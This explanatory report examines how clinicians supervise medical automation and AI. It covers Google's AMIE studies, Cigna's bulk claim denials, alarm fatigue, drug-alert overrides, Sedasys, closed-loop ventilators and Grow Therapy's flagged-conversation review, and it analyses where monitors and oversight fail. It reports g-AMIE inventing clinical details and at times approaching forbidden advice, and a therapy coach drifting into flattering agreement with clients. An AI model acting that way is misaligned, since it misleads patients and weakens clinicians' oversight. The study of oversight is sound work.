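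Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time that doctors had needed for a whole text consultation in an earlier Google study. The 40% saving comes from comparing two studies rather than from the randomised design. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human interviewers' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

#### Edits that often did not help

The reviewing doctors were engaged. Across all three groups, they judged that about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed a clinically significant edit. They consistently corrected details the AI had made up and often added urgent referrals or tests.

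Yet the doctors' edits didn't reliably improve the result. For g-AMIE's cases, the edits made the diagnoses better in 4 scenarios, worse in 13, and no different in the other 43. The raters also thought the doctors had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. The experiment with simulated errands had a similar result.

Vedadi and colleagues point out that the pattern may partly be regression toward the mean, because changes to very good work are more likely to make it worse. The raters may also have applied different standards from the reviewers, some of whom edited notes with billing or other clinicians in mind. But if good work is hard to improve, approval will add less as AI gets better, unless clinicians learn to leave sound recommendations alone. This is already a concern because g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is far behind current models.

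Several of the problems came from gaps in the reviewers' information and authority, not from inattention. Reviewers couldn't question the patient directly. In interviews with seven of them, some said they had wanted to phone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance, but the software offered only two choices. They also wanted to know whether the patient was supposed to be in a clinic or an emergency department, because the right advice depends on the setting.

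Raters also found that g-AMIE kept to the rule against giving advice in only 90% of consultations. They identified no definite breach, but some cases were borderline, such as suggesting that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Such a suggestion is harmless, but it reaches the patient before any doctor has approved it.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. The researchers planted no errors, so they couldn't calculate the share of errors that reviewers caught, and the study was too short to show whether reviewers would grow complacent after months of mostly good notes. Google has since tested the system with real patients in a clinic.

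### Denials signed in bulk at Cigna

Unlike Google's reviewers, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reportedly did not have time to read each case. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") process, which identifies claims where the treatment doesn't match a diagnosis Cigna will pay for. A company doctor then signs the denials. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in one month.

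Cigna's system let doctors reject a claim without opening the patient's file. At 1.2 seconds per claim, 300,000 denials take doctors a total of 100 hours. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, in Becker's Payer Issues, quotes a former Cigna doctor who told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit", and said that 50 claims took 10 seconds.

The doctors lacked time and, unless they opened the file, information, so the problem wasn't a lapse of vigilance. Nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, however alert they are, and the software was built so that the doctors didn't have to. Longer handling times may also be too short. For requests to approve expensive care in advance, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed a handling time of four minutes, according to a ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a US doctors' group. A former medical director recalled colleagues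 saying they couldn't do those cases well in four minutes.

Cigna disputes this account. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (InsuranceNewsNet) reports that Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said it created the process to speed up payment for certain routine procedures. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It is reasonable to argue that matching a billing code to a list doesn't need a doctor's judgement, but if so, the doctor's signature adds no protection and the company should not present it as medical review.

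PxDx concerned payment rather than treatment, and a denial saves the insurer money, so its doctors had different incentives from hospital doctors. The case still shows how cursory approval can become when an organisation wants speed and nobody measures review quality.

#### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse the company of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review". At the end of March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

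The judge dismissed the demands for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, according to Thomson Reuters in *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*. Courthouse News reports that the judge also dismissed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, whose cases Cigna said had not gone through PxDx. The ruling did not decide whether the process was lawful.

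Another plaintiff dropped out under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, leaving two. A further *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed later that month, records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides had agreed to share witness interviews with a similar class action in Connecticut. More than three years after the investigation, no court has ruled on whether a signature that takes about a second counts as a doctor's review.

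### Detection without AI after a period of using it

Approving recommendations might also weaken the skill clinicians need to judge them. The main field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination, and the doctor decides what to do about each one.

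In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, they used AI in only some examinations. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

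| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues interpret this as a sign that regular use of AI made the doctors worse at finding adenomas unaided.

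Other changes between the two periods may explain the result. The patients were different, and a group with fewer adenomas would produce a lower rate even if the doctors searched just as well. The centres' workload also rose, from 795 examinations in the study's first period to 1,382 in its second, and busier doctors may search less thoroughly.

The doctors also found adenomas less often with AI than they had before they got it, which adds to the doubt because trials have generally found that these tools increase detection. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI. It could have been a loss of skill large enough to outweigh the tool's help, but a change in patients or workload would explain the drop equally well.

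Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and searched less actively when it was off. That failure of attention might disappear after a few days without AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, then test both groups unaided several times over the following weeks.

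## Studies of clinicians watching monitors and automatic devices

Clinicians were watching machines long before the current debate about AI. An anaesthetist may sit for hours beside a stable patient whose breathing a ventilator controls, watching a display of vital signs with little else to do. This is live monitoring, although the anaesthetist is mainly looking for problems with the patient and only secondarily for machine errors.

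### Anaesthetists' attention in the operating room

Loeb (1993), in *A measure of intraoperative attention to monitor displays*, tested how quickly anaesthetists notice a change on the patient monitor. Loeb added a simulated reading to the display and made it abnormal from time to time during 60 operations involving eight trainees. The trainees took 61 seconds on average to respond and missed 16% of the 439 abnormal values, although each value stayed on the screen for five minutes.

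That miss rate may be an overestimate, because the simulated number had nothing to do with the patient. APSF, a US foundation for anaesthesia safety, describes a follow-up study that tried to address this by having trainees watch for a signal in a real clinical reading.

Loeb (1994), in *Monitor surveillance and vigilance of anesthesia residents*, found that trainees were less vigilant towards the monitor while putting patients to sleep and waking them up, when they were busiest. Laboratory experiments on vigilance would suggest the opposite, with the worst lapses in the long, quiet middle of an operation. The trainees also usually looked at the monitor several times before noticing the abnormal value, so counting glances would have overstated how much they took in. AHRQ's *Teaching anesthesia during surgery may be a distraction* reports that anaesthetists who were teaching responded more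 slowly to an alarm light than colleagues who weren't, again at the beginning and end of the operation.

Looking away from the screen at those times can be reasonable, because someone placing a breathing tube learns a great deal from the patient's chest and colour. But a busy clinician will be slow to notice anything that appears only on the screen.

#### Reading during operations

Some anaesthetists read during quiet periods, a practice their colleagues have argued about for years. *Effects of Intraoperative Reading on Vigilance and Workload during Anesthesia Care* (Slagle and Weinger, 2009) provided the first objective evidence. Trained observers sat in on 172 routine operations at two San Diego teaching hospitals and recorded what the anaesthesia provider was doing. At random intervals of 7 to 15 minutes, they switched on a red light beside the monitors and timed the provider's response.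 The participants didn't know that the researchers were interested in reading.

The clinicians read in 60 of the 172 cases (35%), and in those cases they spent about a quarter of the middle phase of the anaesthetic reading. Nobody read while putting a patient to sleep or waking one up. The table gives averages for the middle phase.

| Measure | While reading | Same cases, not reading | Cases with no reading |
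|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the light | 27.9 seconds | 29.4 seconds | 26.5 seconds |
| Share of time spent looking at monitors | 14.6% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Workload, as participants rated it (6 to 20) | 7.9 | 8.9 | 9.0 |

The differences in response time weren't statistically significant. While reading, people cut back on record keeping, conversation and manual tasks, but they looked at the monitors about as much as before. The slowest response, more than eight minutes, came from someone who wasn't reading.

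This evidence in favor of reading is weaker than it may appear. People read when they had little else to do, and we don't know how fast they would have responded at those moments if they hadn't been reading. Response times also varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate slowing. Most participants were trainees, and they were responding to a light rather than to a deteriorating patient. Slagle and Weinger saw no patient harmed, but they had far too few cases to compare outcomes.

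The study is evidence against the idea that supervisors must watch a display constantly to be useful. It also suggests that being able to choose when to look away matters. An anaesthetist can put a book down when the patient needs attention, but can't choose when a student will ask a question or a second patient will arrive. A hospital that fills supervisors' quiet time with other duties may therefore lose the benefit of that choice.

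### Alarms and alarm fatigue

Anaesthetists can look away partly because the monitor sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Nurses in intensive care depend on alarms even more, since they often have two patients and can't watch both. This is intervention by exception, which Bainbridge preferred to constant watching.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. They counted 381,560 audible alarms, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms that signalled one of six heart rhythm disturbances that the researchers considered clinically important, and judged 88.8% of these alarms false.

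At that rate, a nurse with two patients hears about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift. Spending one minute on each would take more than three hours. Even conscientious nurses have to ignore or silence some alarms to get through their other work.

An alarm can also be correct but require no action. Drew and colleagues confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal heart rhythm, but in 93% of these the rhythm was too brief to need treatment. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, cite earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were "actionable", meaning they required an intervention within a certain time. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes an older count from a children's unit, where only 5% of 2,176 alarms in a week led to a change in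 treatment, while 68% were false and 26% resulted from staff handling the patient or equipment.

These percentages depend on how "actionable" is defined. Klopfenstein and colleagues don't count examining the patient as an intervention, so they class an alarm as "nonactionable" when it prompts only a useful look and some reassurance. Even on a generous definition, most alarms would probably waste the nurse's time.

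People who hear many pointless alarms become less responsive to all alarms, which is known as alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues recount a death that the US press reported in 2010. A monitor sounded several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and none of the staff on the unit remembered hearing them. Government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

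Some unnecessary alarms come from settings that a hospital can change. The San Francisco monitors beeped for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm that can last for years, although the manufacturer's default was a silent message. Patients who were always in atrial fibrillation set off the alarm repeatedly. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding it only when the rhythm starts or stops. Other false alarms arose because the software relied on a weak signal from one electrode when another electrode had a clear one. Tuning every alarm this way would raise the dilemma of where to set the threshold, but a hospital can remove alarms that give staff no new information.

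Klopfenstein and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows whether fewer nonactionable alarms would reduce alarm fatigue. It seems likely, but researchers had only recently developed a validated questionnaire to measure the fatigue and had not yet used it to test a remedy.

The monitors also partly addressed Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm system fails. If electrical interference went on too long, they stopped detecting abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones, and made a continuous foghorn sound as a warning. This helps only if someone responds to one more noise.

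### Overridden drug alerts

Prescribing software supervises doctors on the same principle. It lets most orders through and interrupts when it finds a possible allergy, a dangerous drug combination or an unsuitable dose. The doctor can change the order or override the alert.

In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Some doctors surely dismiss alerts without thinking, but a doctor may also override an alert because it is wrong or because they have already considered the risk. For instance, doctors switching a patient from heparin to warfarin often give both drugs for several days because warfarin is slow to work, and they already know about the bleeding risk that triggers an alert each time.

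Karen Nanji and colleagues published a study in 2014 of outpatient prescribing at a large US academic medical centre. Prescribers overrode about half of roughly 157,000 alerts, and reviewers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The results for two types of alert show how little can be learned from an override rate alone.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
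|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts equally often. They were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts, so the hospital needed better alerts or more accurate allergy lists. But they were usually wrong to override the kidney-function alerts, which they needed to take more seriously. Correctly dismissing allergy alerts all day may well have got them into the habit of dismissing other alerts too, though the study didn't test that.

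A hospital that measures supervision by how often staff accept a machine's flags would have missed this. To catch it, the hospital would have to review what happened in a sample of the overridden cases.

### Sedasys

Sedasys gave a drug by itself, whereas monitors and alerts leave treatment to a person. The machine, from the Johnson & Johnson company Ethicon Endo-Surgery, delivered propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. Propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and its US label allows only people trained in general anaesthesia to give it. Ethicon wanted a gastroenterologist and a nurse to be able to give the drug with the machine's help.

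The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how Sedasys worked. After a clinician entered a dose rate, the machine calculated a first dose, gave it over three minutes and then kept the infusion running while it measured the patient's blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested wakefulness by buzzing a handset and timing how long the patient took to press a button. It capped the starting rate and enforced a three-minute wait between increases.

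If blood oxygen fell to 92%, the machine sounded a yellow alarm, paused the drug and later resumed it at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing or oxygen fell further, it sounded a red alarm and stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. It left the response to low blood pressure to the doctor, because oversedation is only one of several causes.

Sedasys also increased the flow of oxygen as the patient's oxygen level dropped. This protects the patient but can hide failing breathing, the kind of masking Bainbridge warned about. Sedasys had a second sensor for exhaled carbon dioxide, which shows missing breaths sooner than the oxygen level does.

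Clinicians could press a button for an extra dose when a patient was uncomfortable, and they did so in 77% of the trial's colonoscopies. Only a 90-second timer could block the dose. During an alarm for low oxygen or stopped breathing, the machine warned against an extra dose but still allowed it, so the supervising clinician could increase the patient's risk as well as reduce it.

#### The trial and the approval conditions

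Ethicon tested Sedasys against the usual sedatives in 1,000 patients at eight US sites. Among colonoscopy patients, 5% of those sedated with Sedasys had a significant drop in oxygen, compared with 15% of the others. Across both procedures, 2.4% of Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 1.0% of the others. Only the Sedasys patients received propofol, so the effect of automation can't be separated from that of the drug.

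The deep sedation worried the FDA. An advisory panel had voted 8 to 2 in 2009 for approval with conditions, but the agency did not approve the machine until May 2013. Its conditions were unusually specific about supervision:

- The person monitoring the patient could have no part in the endoscopy.
- That person needed training in the drug's effects on breathing and circulation.
- An anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available.
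- Only relatively healthy adults could have the treatment.

The FDA also required a study of how trained users responded to the alarms in routine practice. Ethicon was to enrol 866 patients and record every response. The expected response rate was 100%, and a single confirmed failure would have kept the requirement for an anaesthesia professional in place. Few regulators have demanded such a direct test of on-the-loop supervision. Even if users had responded to all of 100 alarms, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 3%. No results seem to have been published.

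#### Use and withdrawal

*One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Ross, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes 2,677 colonoscopies with Sedasys at Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle. Twenty patients had mild drops in oxygen, which staff treated by lifting the chin and reducing or pausing the drug. Two briefly needed a breathing mask. None had a serious complication from the sedation.

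With no serious complications in 2,677 patients, the true rate is probably below about 1 in 900. That is reassuring for a sedative given to fairly healthy people, but the study was too small to rule out rare deaths. Ross and colleagues compared recovery times with those of earlier patients rather than running a randomised trial, and five of the researchers had been consultants for Sedasys.

Ethicon withdrew the Sedasys machine in 2016. *The Sinking of Sedasys*, from AORN, the US association of operating-room nurses, reports that the company said it wanted to concentrate on "high growth" opportunities and denied that safety was a reason. The machine was a poor deal for hospitals, which paid $150 to $200 per case for supplies that insurers didn't reimburse separately, whereas an anaesthetist could bill insurers separately. The FDA's conditions also ruled out many patients and required an anaesthesia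 professional nearby, which removed much of the saving.

ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* records a 2015 recall in the FDA's most serious class, after cleaning methods that the instructions didn't specify damaged the control unit's plastic. This was Sedasys's one serious safety problem, and it was unrelated to supervision. The machine's withdrawal from the market is therefore poor evidence that clinicians can't supervise automatic sedation, but it does show that strict supervision can cost so much that a hospital has little reason to automate.

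### Closed-loop ventilation

A closed-loop device measures a patient and adjusts treatment in response, without waiting for a clinician. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on ventilators from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, does this for patients who can't breathe adequately on their own. The manufacturer advertises that it turns the user "from a knob-turner into a supervisor", which describes a move from manual work to being "on the loop".

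The ventilator changes the size and rate of breaths to keep carbon dioxide within a target range, and changes the oxygen supply and air pressure to do the same for blood oxygen. Staff select the patient's condition, which determines the targets, and can override those targets at any time. For some patients, such as those with brain injuries, staff still set one of the pressures by hand. The ventilator also reduces its support as patients recover, and restores the previous level if they get into difficulty.

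*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (Sinnige and colleagues, 2026) compared automated closed-loop ventilation with conventional ventilation in seven Dutch and Swiss intensive care units. It analysed 1,201 patients. The main outcome was the number of days, out of the first 28, that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. *ACTiVE*, an independent review of the trial by The Bottom Line, adds details on deaths and complications.

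| Outcome | Closed-loop | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Median days alive and off the ventilator | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Severe lack of oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed a rescue treatment | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The first two differences weren't statistically significant. The other two favoured the machine, but lost significance after Sinnige and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

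The Bottom Line's conclusion that the trial establishes the mode's safety is a little strong. The results are compatible with a death rate anywhere from 14% lower to 25% higher with the machine, and the trial was designed to show that automation was better but did not show this. The comparison was demanding, though, because staff in the conventional group followed careful protocols and checked at least three times a day whether patients could manage with less support. A machine that does about as well as that might be valuable in a hospital with fewer staff, provided that those staff can supervise it.

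The trial didn't report how often the ventilator chose badly or how often a clinician noticed, so it doesn't show whether clinicians could catch its bad choices. Patients in the closed-loop group spent a median of 96% of their ventilated hours in the automatic mode, so staff rarely switched it off. This may be because they had no reason to, or because they had stopped checking for one.

### Laboratory results released without review

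Laboratories have automated far more decisions than intensive care units have. A technologist used to review and approve each blood result before releasing it to the doctor. With autoverification, software releases routine results immediately and holds the rest for a person to review.

The rules are mostly simple. The software checks whether the analyser reported a fault, whether the result is within set limits, and whether the sample looks damaged. It may also run a "delta check", which compares the result with the patient's previous one. Suppose a patient's potassium was normal yesterday and is dangerously high today. Burst blood cells leak potassium, so if the analyser also detects signs of burst cells, the damaged sample probably caused the high reading, and a technologist will ask for a new sample.

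The share of results that software can release this way depends on the test and the rules. Matthew Krasowski and colleagues reported in 2014 that the chemistry laboratory at the University of Iowa's hospital released more than 99% of its results automatically. At a rate of 99%, technologists in a laboratory that produces 10,000 results a day would have 100 to examine and could spend several minutes on each.

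Laboratories also check the analyser in a way that doesn't rely on anyone noticing an odd result. They regularly run control samples with known values through it. If a control comes out wrong, staff can stop the automatic release and investigate. This would detect an analyser that was reading every patient slightly high, which a technologist approving plausible results one at a time could easily miss.

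Control samples can't reveal a problem with a particular patient's sample, however, such as the one drawn from a heparin line. A delta check may catch the problem if the clotting time has jumped since the patient's last test. Otherwise the software will probably release the result, and so would a technologist, who has the same numbers and wasn't at the bedside.

### Conditions that may make monitoring workable

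The sedation machine, the ventilator and the laboratory software share some features that make them less dependent on a watchful person. One is frequent measurement. Sedasys and the ventilator measure the patient continuously, so the effect of a bad adjustment soon appears in the readings. Laboratories test most patients only occasionally, but they check the analyser more often, using control samples.

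The machines' tasks are also narrow. Each machine controls a few quantities with a known acceptable range, so designers can write a rule for when to call someone. They also know many of the situations in which the machine shouldn't be trusted. The ventilation trial excluded patients whose blood oxygen readings were unreliable, for example after carbon monoxide poisoning, because the ventilator would have adjusted treatment based on a false number.

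Finally, someone usually has time to correct an error. Patients in the Sedasys trial recovered from sedation within about three minutes on average, so stopping the drug undid most of its effect quickly. The machine also stopped the drug automatically when breathing failed, which gave an inattentive supervisor some extra time. A ventilator cannot safely stop in the same way, so it returns to a higher level of support instead. A laboratory can correct a released result, but the correction helps only if the doctor hasn't yet acted on the result.

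These features are plausible but unproven conditions for safe monitoring. Engineers automated these tasks first because they were suitable, so it is hard to know how much the features themselves contributed. No study has removed one feature to see whether supervision got worse, and none measured what share of the machine's own errors clinicians caught.

Heparin software would control one number within limits, and staff could usually correct a wrong rate before it did harm. But the software would receive clotting times hours apart, so a single contaminated sample could cause it to set the wrong rate for a whole night, and a nurse who checked the screen every ten minutes would see nothing wrong.

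## Medical AI that clinicians watch or audit

Acceptable output is much harder to define for AI that talks with patients or reads images than for a ventilator, but clinicians have begun to supervise these systems on the loop too. Published accounts describe the supervision in some detail, but few include a check of how attentive the supervisors were.

### Doctors watching Google's AI interview patients

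*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's conversational system, AMIE, with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with an urgent care appointment typed out their problem to AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked questions, then told them which diagnoses were possible and what they might discuss with their clinician. A doctor watched as this information went straight to the patient, whereas in Google's earlier study with actors a doctor had to authorise it first.

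Seven board-certified internists shared the job of watching. The patient's screen appeared on a video call, and the doctor followed the whole conversation with camera and microphone off. The researchers trained the doctors to interrupt for any of four reasons:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the conversation
- potential for clinical harm, in the doctor's judgement
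- a request from the patient to stop

After the chat, the supervising doctor spoke to the patient on the same call and corrected any errors AMIE had made. This eased the dilemma that Dekker and Woods found in air traffic control, because a doctor who noticed a small error could wait a few minutes to correct it. The patient was unlikely to act on the error before then.

No doctor stopped a conversation, but three spoke up during or after one. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

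#### What zero stops can show

With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 3% of those would be more than 40 conversations.

The study's cases were also easier than a clinic would normally see. The study excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help for a mental health problem, and the clinic's staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which probably discouraged them from testing the system's limits. After 50 conversations, the researchers switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash because it had become slow. Neither version therefore had more than about 50 supervised conversations.

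A count of zero is also ambiguous, because AMIE may have done nothing that called for a stop or the doctors may have missed something. Nobody planted errors or measured how closely the doctors were reading.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. Three other doctors later rated each conversation and rarely criticised it. They rated AMIE's questions about family history unfavourably in four cases, about past illnesses in two and about medication in one. A review of patients' charts eight weeks after the visit found that AMIE's list had omitted the final diagnosis in 10 of 98 cases. A doctor watching live could hardly have known that, and an incomplete list does limited harm when the patient is about to see a clinician.

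The doctors who rated the conversations could also have marked every point at which they would have interrupted. Comparing those marks with the supervisors' interruptions would have given a rough catch rate. The closest thing to such a check came after the first ten patients, when the researchers paused and read all the transcripts to make sure the supervision was working. They left the protocol unchanged, but they couldn't have learned much about rare lapses from ten conversations.

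Five of the seven supervisors gave interviews afterwards. They said the conversations largely proceeded without their help once the patient had logged in, so they mostly observed. Laboratory studies suggest that people's attention slips in this role. But each doctor supervised only about 14 conversations over seven months, too few to get used to a reliable machine, so the study provides little evidence about doctors who would do this every day.

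Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that continuous supervision is resource-intensive, but suggest it can serve as a "gold standard" for safety. A doctor who has to watch all of each chat saves no time by having AMIE conduct it. As a second safeguard, the clinician who saw the patient was supposed to receive the transcript before the appointment, but in 16 of 60 surveys, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read it. The main obstacle seems to have been delivery, because research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it.

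The feasibility study showed that a clinic can organise live supervision and that patients will accept it. It had no comparison group, so it can't show that supervision made anyone safer. Alphabet funded the study, and one of its senior authors, Adam Rodman, defends the doctor's role on grounds other than catching errors.

### Therabot and Mo

Brodeur and colleagues summarise how two other chatbots have been supervised more loosely. In the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, staff monitored every response and contacted patients if one was inappropriate or raised an immediate safety concern. Mo, a chatbot from the French health insurer Alan, answers medical questions, and a doctor has to rate each reply within 15 minutes.

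Mo's arrangement falls between live monitoring and audit. A person checks every reply, but the patient may already have read it and acted on it. A fifteen-minute delay matters much more if the chatbot has told someone with chest pain to wait until morning than if it has given advice about a rash.

If a doctor stops reviewing Mo's replies, compulsory ratings will be missing, whereas AMIE's supervisors, who watched silently, could stop paying attention without leaving any trace. The ratings can't expose a doctor who marks every reply as good without reading it. Alan could look for that by recording how long each rating takes, though a plausible reading time wouldn't prove that the doctor had thought about the reply.

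Both chatbots reportedly needed few safety interventions but, as with AMIE, that is reassuring only if the people watching would have noticed a problem.

### Flagged conversations at Grow Therapy

Grow Therapy connects US patients with more than 25,000 mental health clinicians and offers an AI coach for use between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company supervised 352,649 conversations over about ten months. Software selects the conversations that need attention, and clinicians review those and a random sample of the rest. Nobody approves the coach's replies or watches them live.

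#### Design rules and the safety model

Supervision starts with the coach's instructions, which licensed psychologists wrote and which limit it to helping clients reflect and practise skills. It may not diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide someone through trauma or handle a crisis. It should refer these matters to the client's therapist or to other appropriate help.

The company tests new versions in simulated conversations before clients use them. In one conversation, the simulated client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals taking extra doses of a prescribed drug. Another language model grades the coach's performance, and staff compare a sample of its grades with human ratings. Testers also try to trick the coach into abandoning its rules and check that it doesn't treat harmless remarks as emergencies.

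While the coach prepares each reply, a separate safety model checks the client's message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence from a partner or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the system may ask whether the client feels safe and suggest sources of support. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

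As with Sedasys, the automatic pause gives a slow supervisor extra time. But the client may still be waiting for help, and Scult and colleagues don't report how quickly therapists respond.

The safety model checks the client's messages for danger but doesn't check the coach's replies for mistakes. In Dekker and Woods's terms, it detects anomalies rather than exceptions. If a calm client asks a question and the coach gives bad advice, nothing in the client's message would trigger a pause.

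#### What clinicians review afterwards

A later review is the main way to catch the coach's own mistakes. Another language model scores every conversation on qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and social workers then read a selection, prioritizing conversations with a safety event and sampling low-scoring and unusually long ones more heavily.

The reviewers have found at least two recurring faults. The safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the model's thresholds. The coach was taking clients' side in quarrels instead of helping them consider their own part. Staff traced this partly to how much earlier conversation the coach could draw on, which led it to adopt the client's view over many turns. They shortened that memory, and the coach's scores improved.

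A clinician approving one reply at a time might have missed the second fault, because agreeing once with someone who feels hurt is unremarkable. The problem becomes clear only over a whole conversation.

#### What "four times" leaves out

Human reviewers judged flagged conversations to be lower quality about four times as often as unflagged ones, so the scores find problems better than chance. Scult and colleagues also say that the flags capture "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", but the ratio alone can't establish this.

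Suppose that the software flags a share *p* of all conversations, and that problems are four times as common among them as among the rest. The share of all problems that the flags capture is then

4*p* / (1 + 3*p*)

| Share of conversations flagged | Share of all problems captured |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |

The software would have to flag a fifth of all conversations to catch half the problems. Scult and colleagues don't report the share of conversations flagged or the share of problems caught. The earlier comparison between approval and supervision by exception needs these figures for *f*, and without them nobody can tell which would work better here.

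The ratio may also be too high. If reviewers knew that the software had given a conversation a low score, they might have been more likely to judge it poor, which would be automation bias. Scult and colleagues don't say whether reviewers could see the scores.

They reject review of every output partly because of the vigilance research, and they say their own arrangement reduces fatigue and automation bias. But they didn't measure either one, or have clinicians review a full set of conversations for comparison. Such a comparison looks affordable for a week, though full review would be expensive as a permanent arrangement. The coach has roughly 1,160 conversations a day, so if reading one took five minutes (an assumed figure), about 12 people working eight hours could read them all.

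Three of the five authors work for the company, one advises it and one collaborates with it on research. They know the system well and report some of its failures, but an outside evaluation would be stronger evidence.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Many chest X-rays show nothing wrong, and radiologists in some countries have long backlogs. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues finished reports on some of the normal ones without a radiologist. According to Oxipit, the software reports only the images it classifies as healthy with high confidence, and the rest go to a radiologist as usual.

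Hardian Health's article *Clinician in the AI Loop* calls this "on-the-loop" because a person regularly audits a sample of the outputs. Hardian Health is a consultancy, and Oxipit is one of its clients. The label fits the service as a whole, but no radiologist looks at the images outside the sample, so those cases are out of the loop.

#### Choosing the threshold

The hospital or manufacturer has to choose how confident the software must be before it reports an image as normal. With a strict threshold, the software misses few abnormalities but leaves most normal images for radiologists.

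Louis Plesner and colleagues measured this trade-off in a 2024 Danish study. They used a commercial tool off-label, or outside its approved purpose, according to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*. *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the results at three thresholds. The last two columns of the table apply these results to a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 images, half of them unremarkable.

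| Remarkable images missed | Unremarkable images cleared | Images cleared per 1,000 | Remarkable images missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.5% | 122 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 47.1% | 236 | 5 |
| 2% | 52.7% | 264 | 10 |

Moving from the first threshold to the second spares radiologists about 113 more images, or 25 for each additional miss. Moving from the second to the third spares them only 28 more, or fewer than six for each additional miss. The third threshold seems to spare too few images to justify the additional misses, but the choice between the first two depends on what the software misses.

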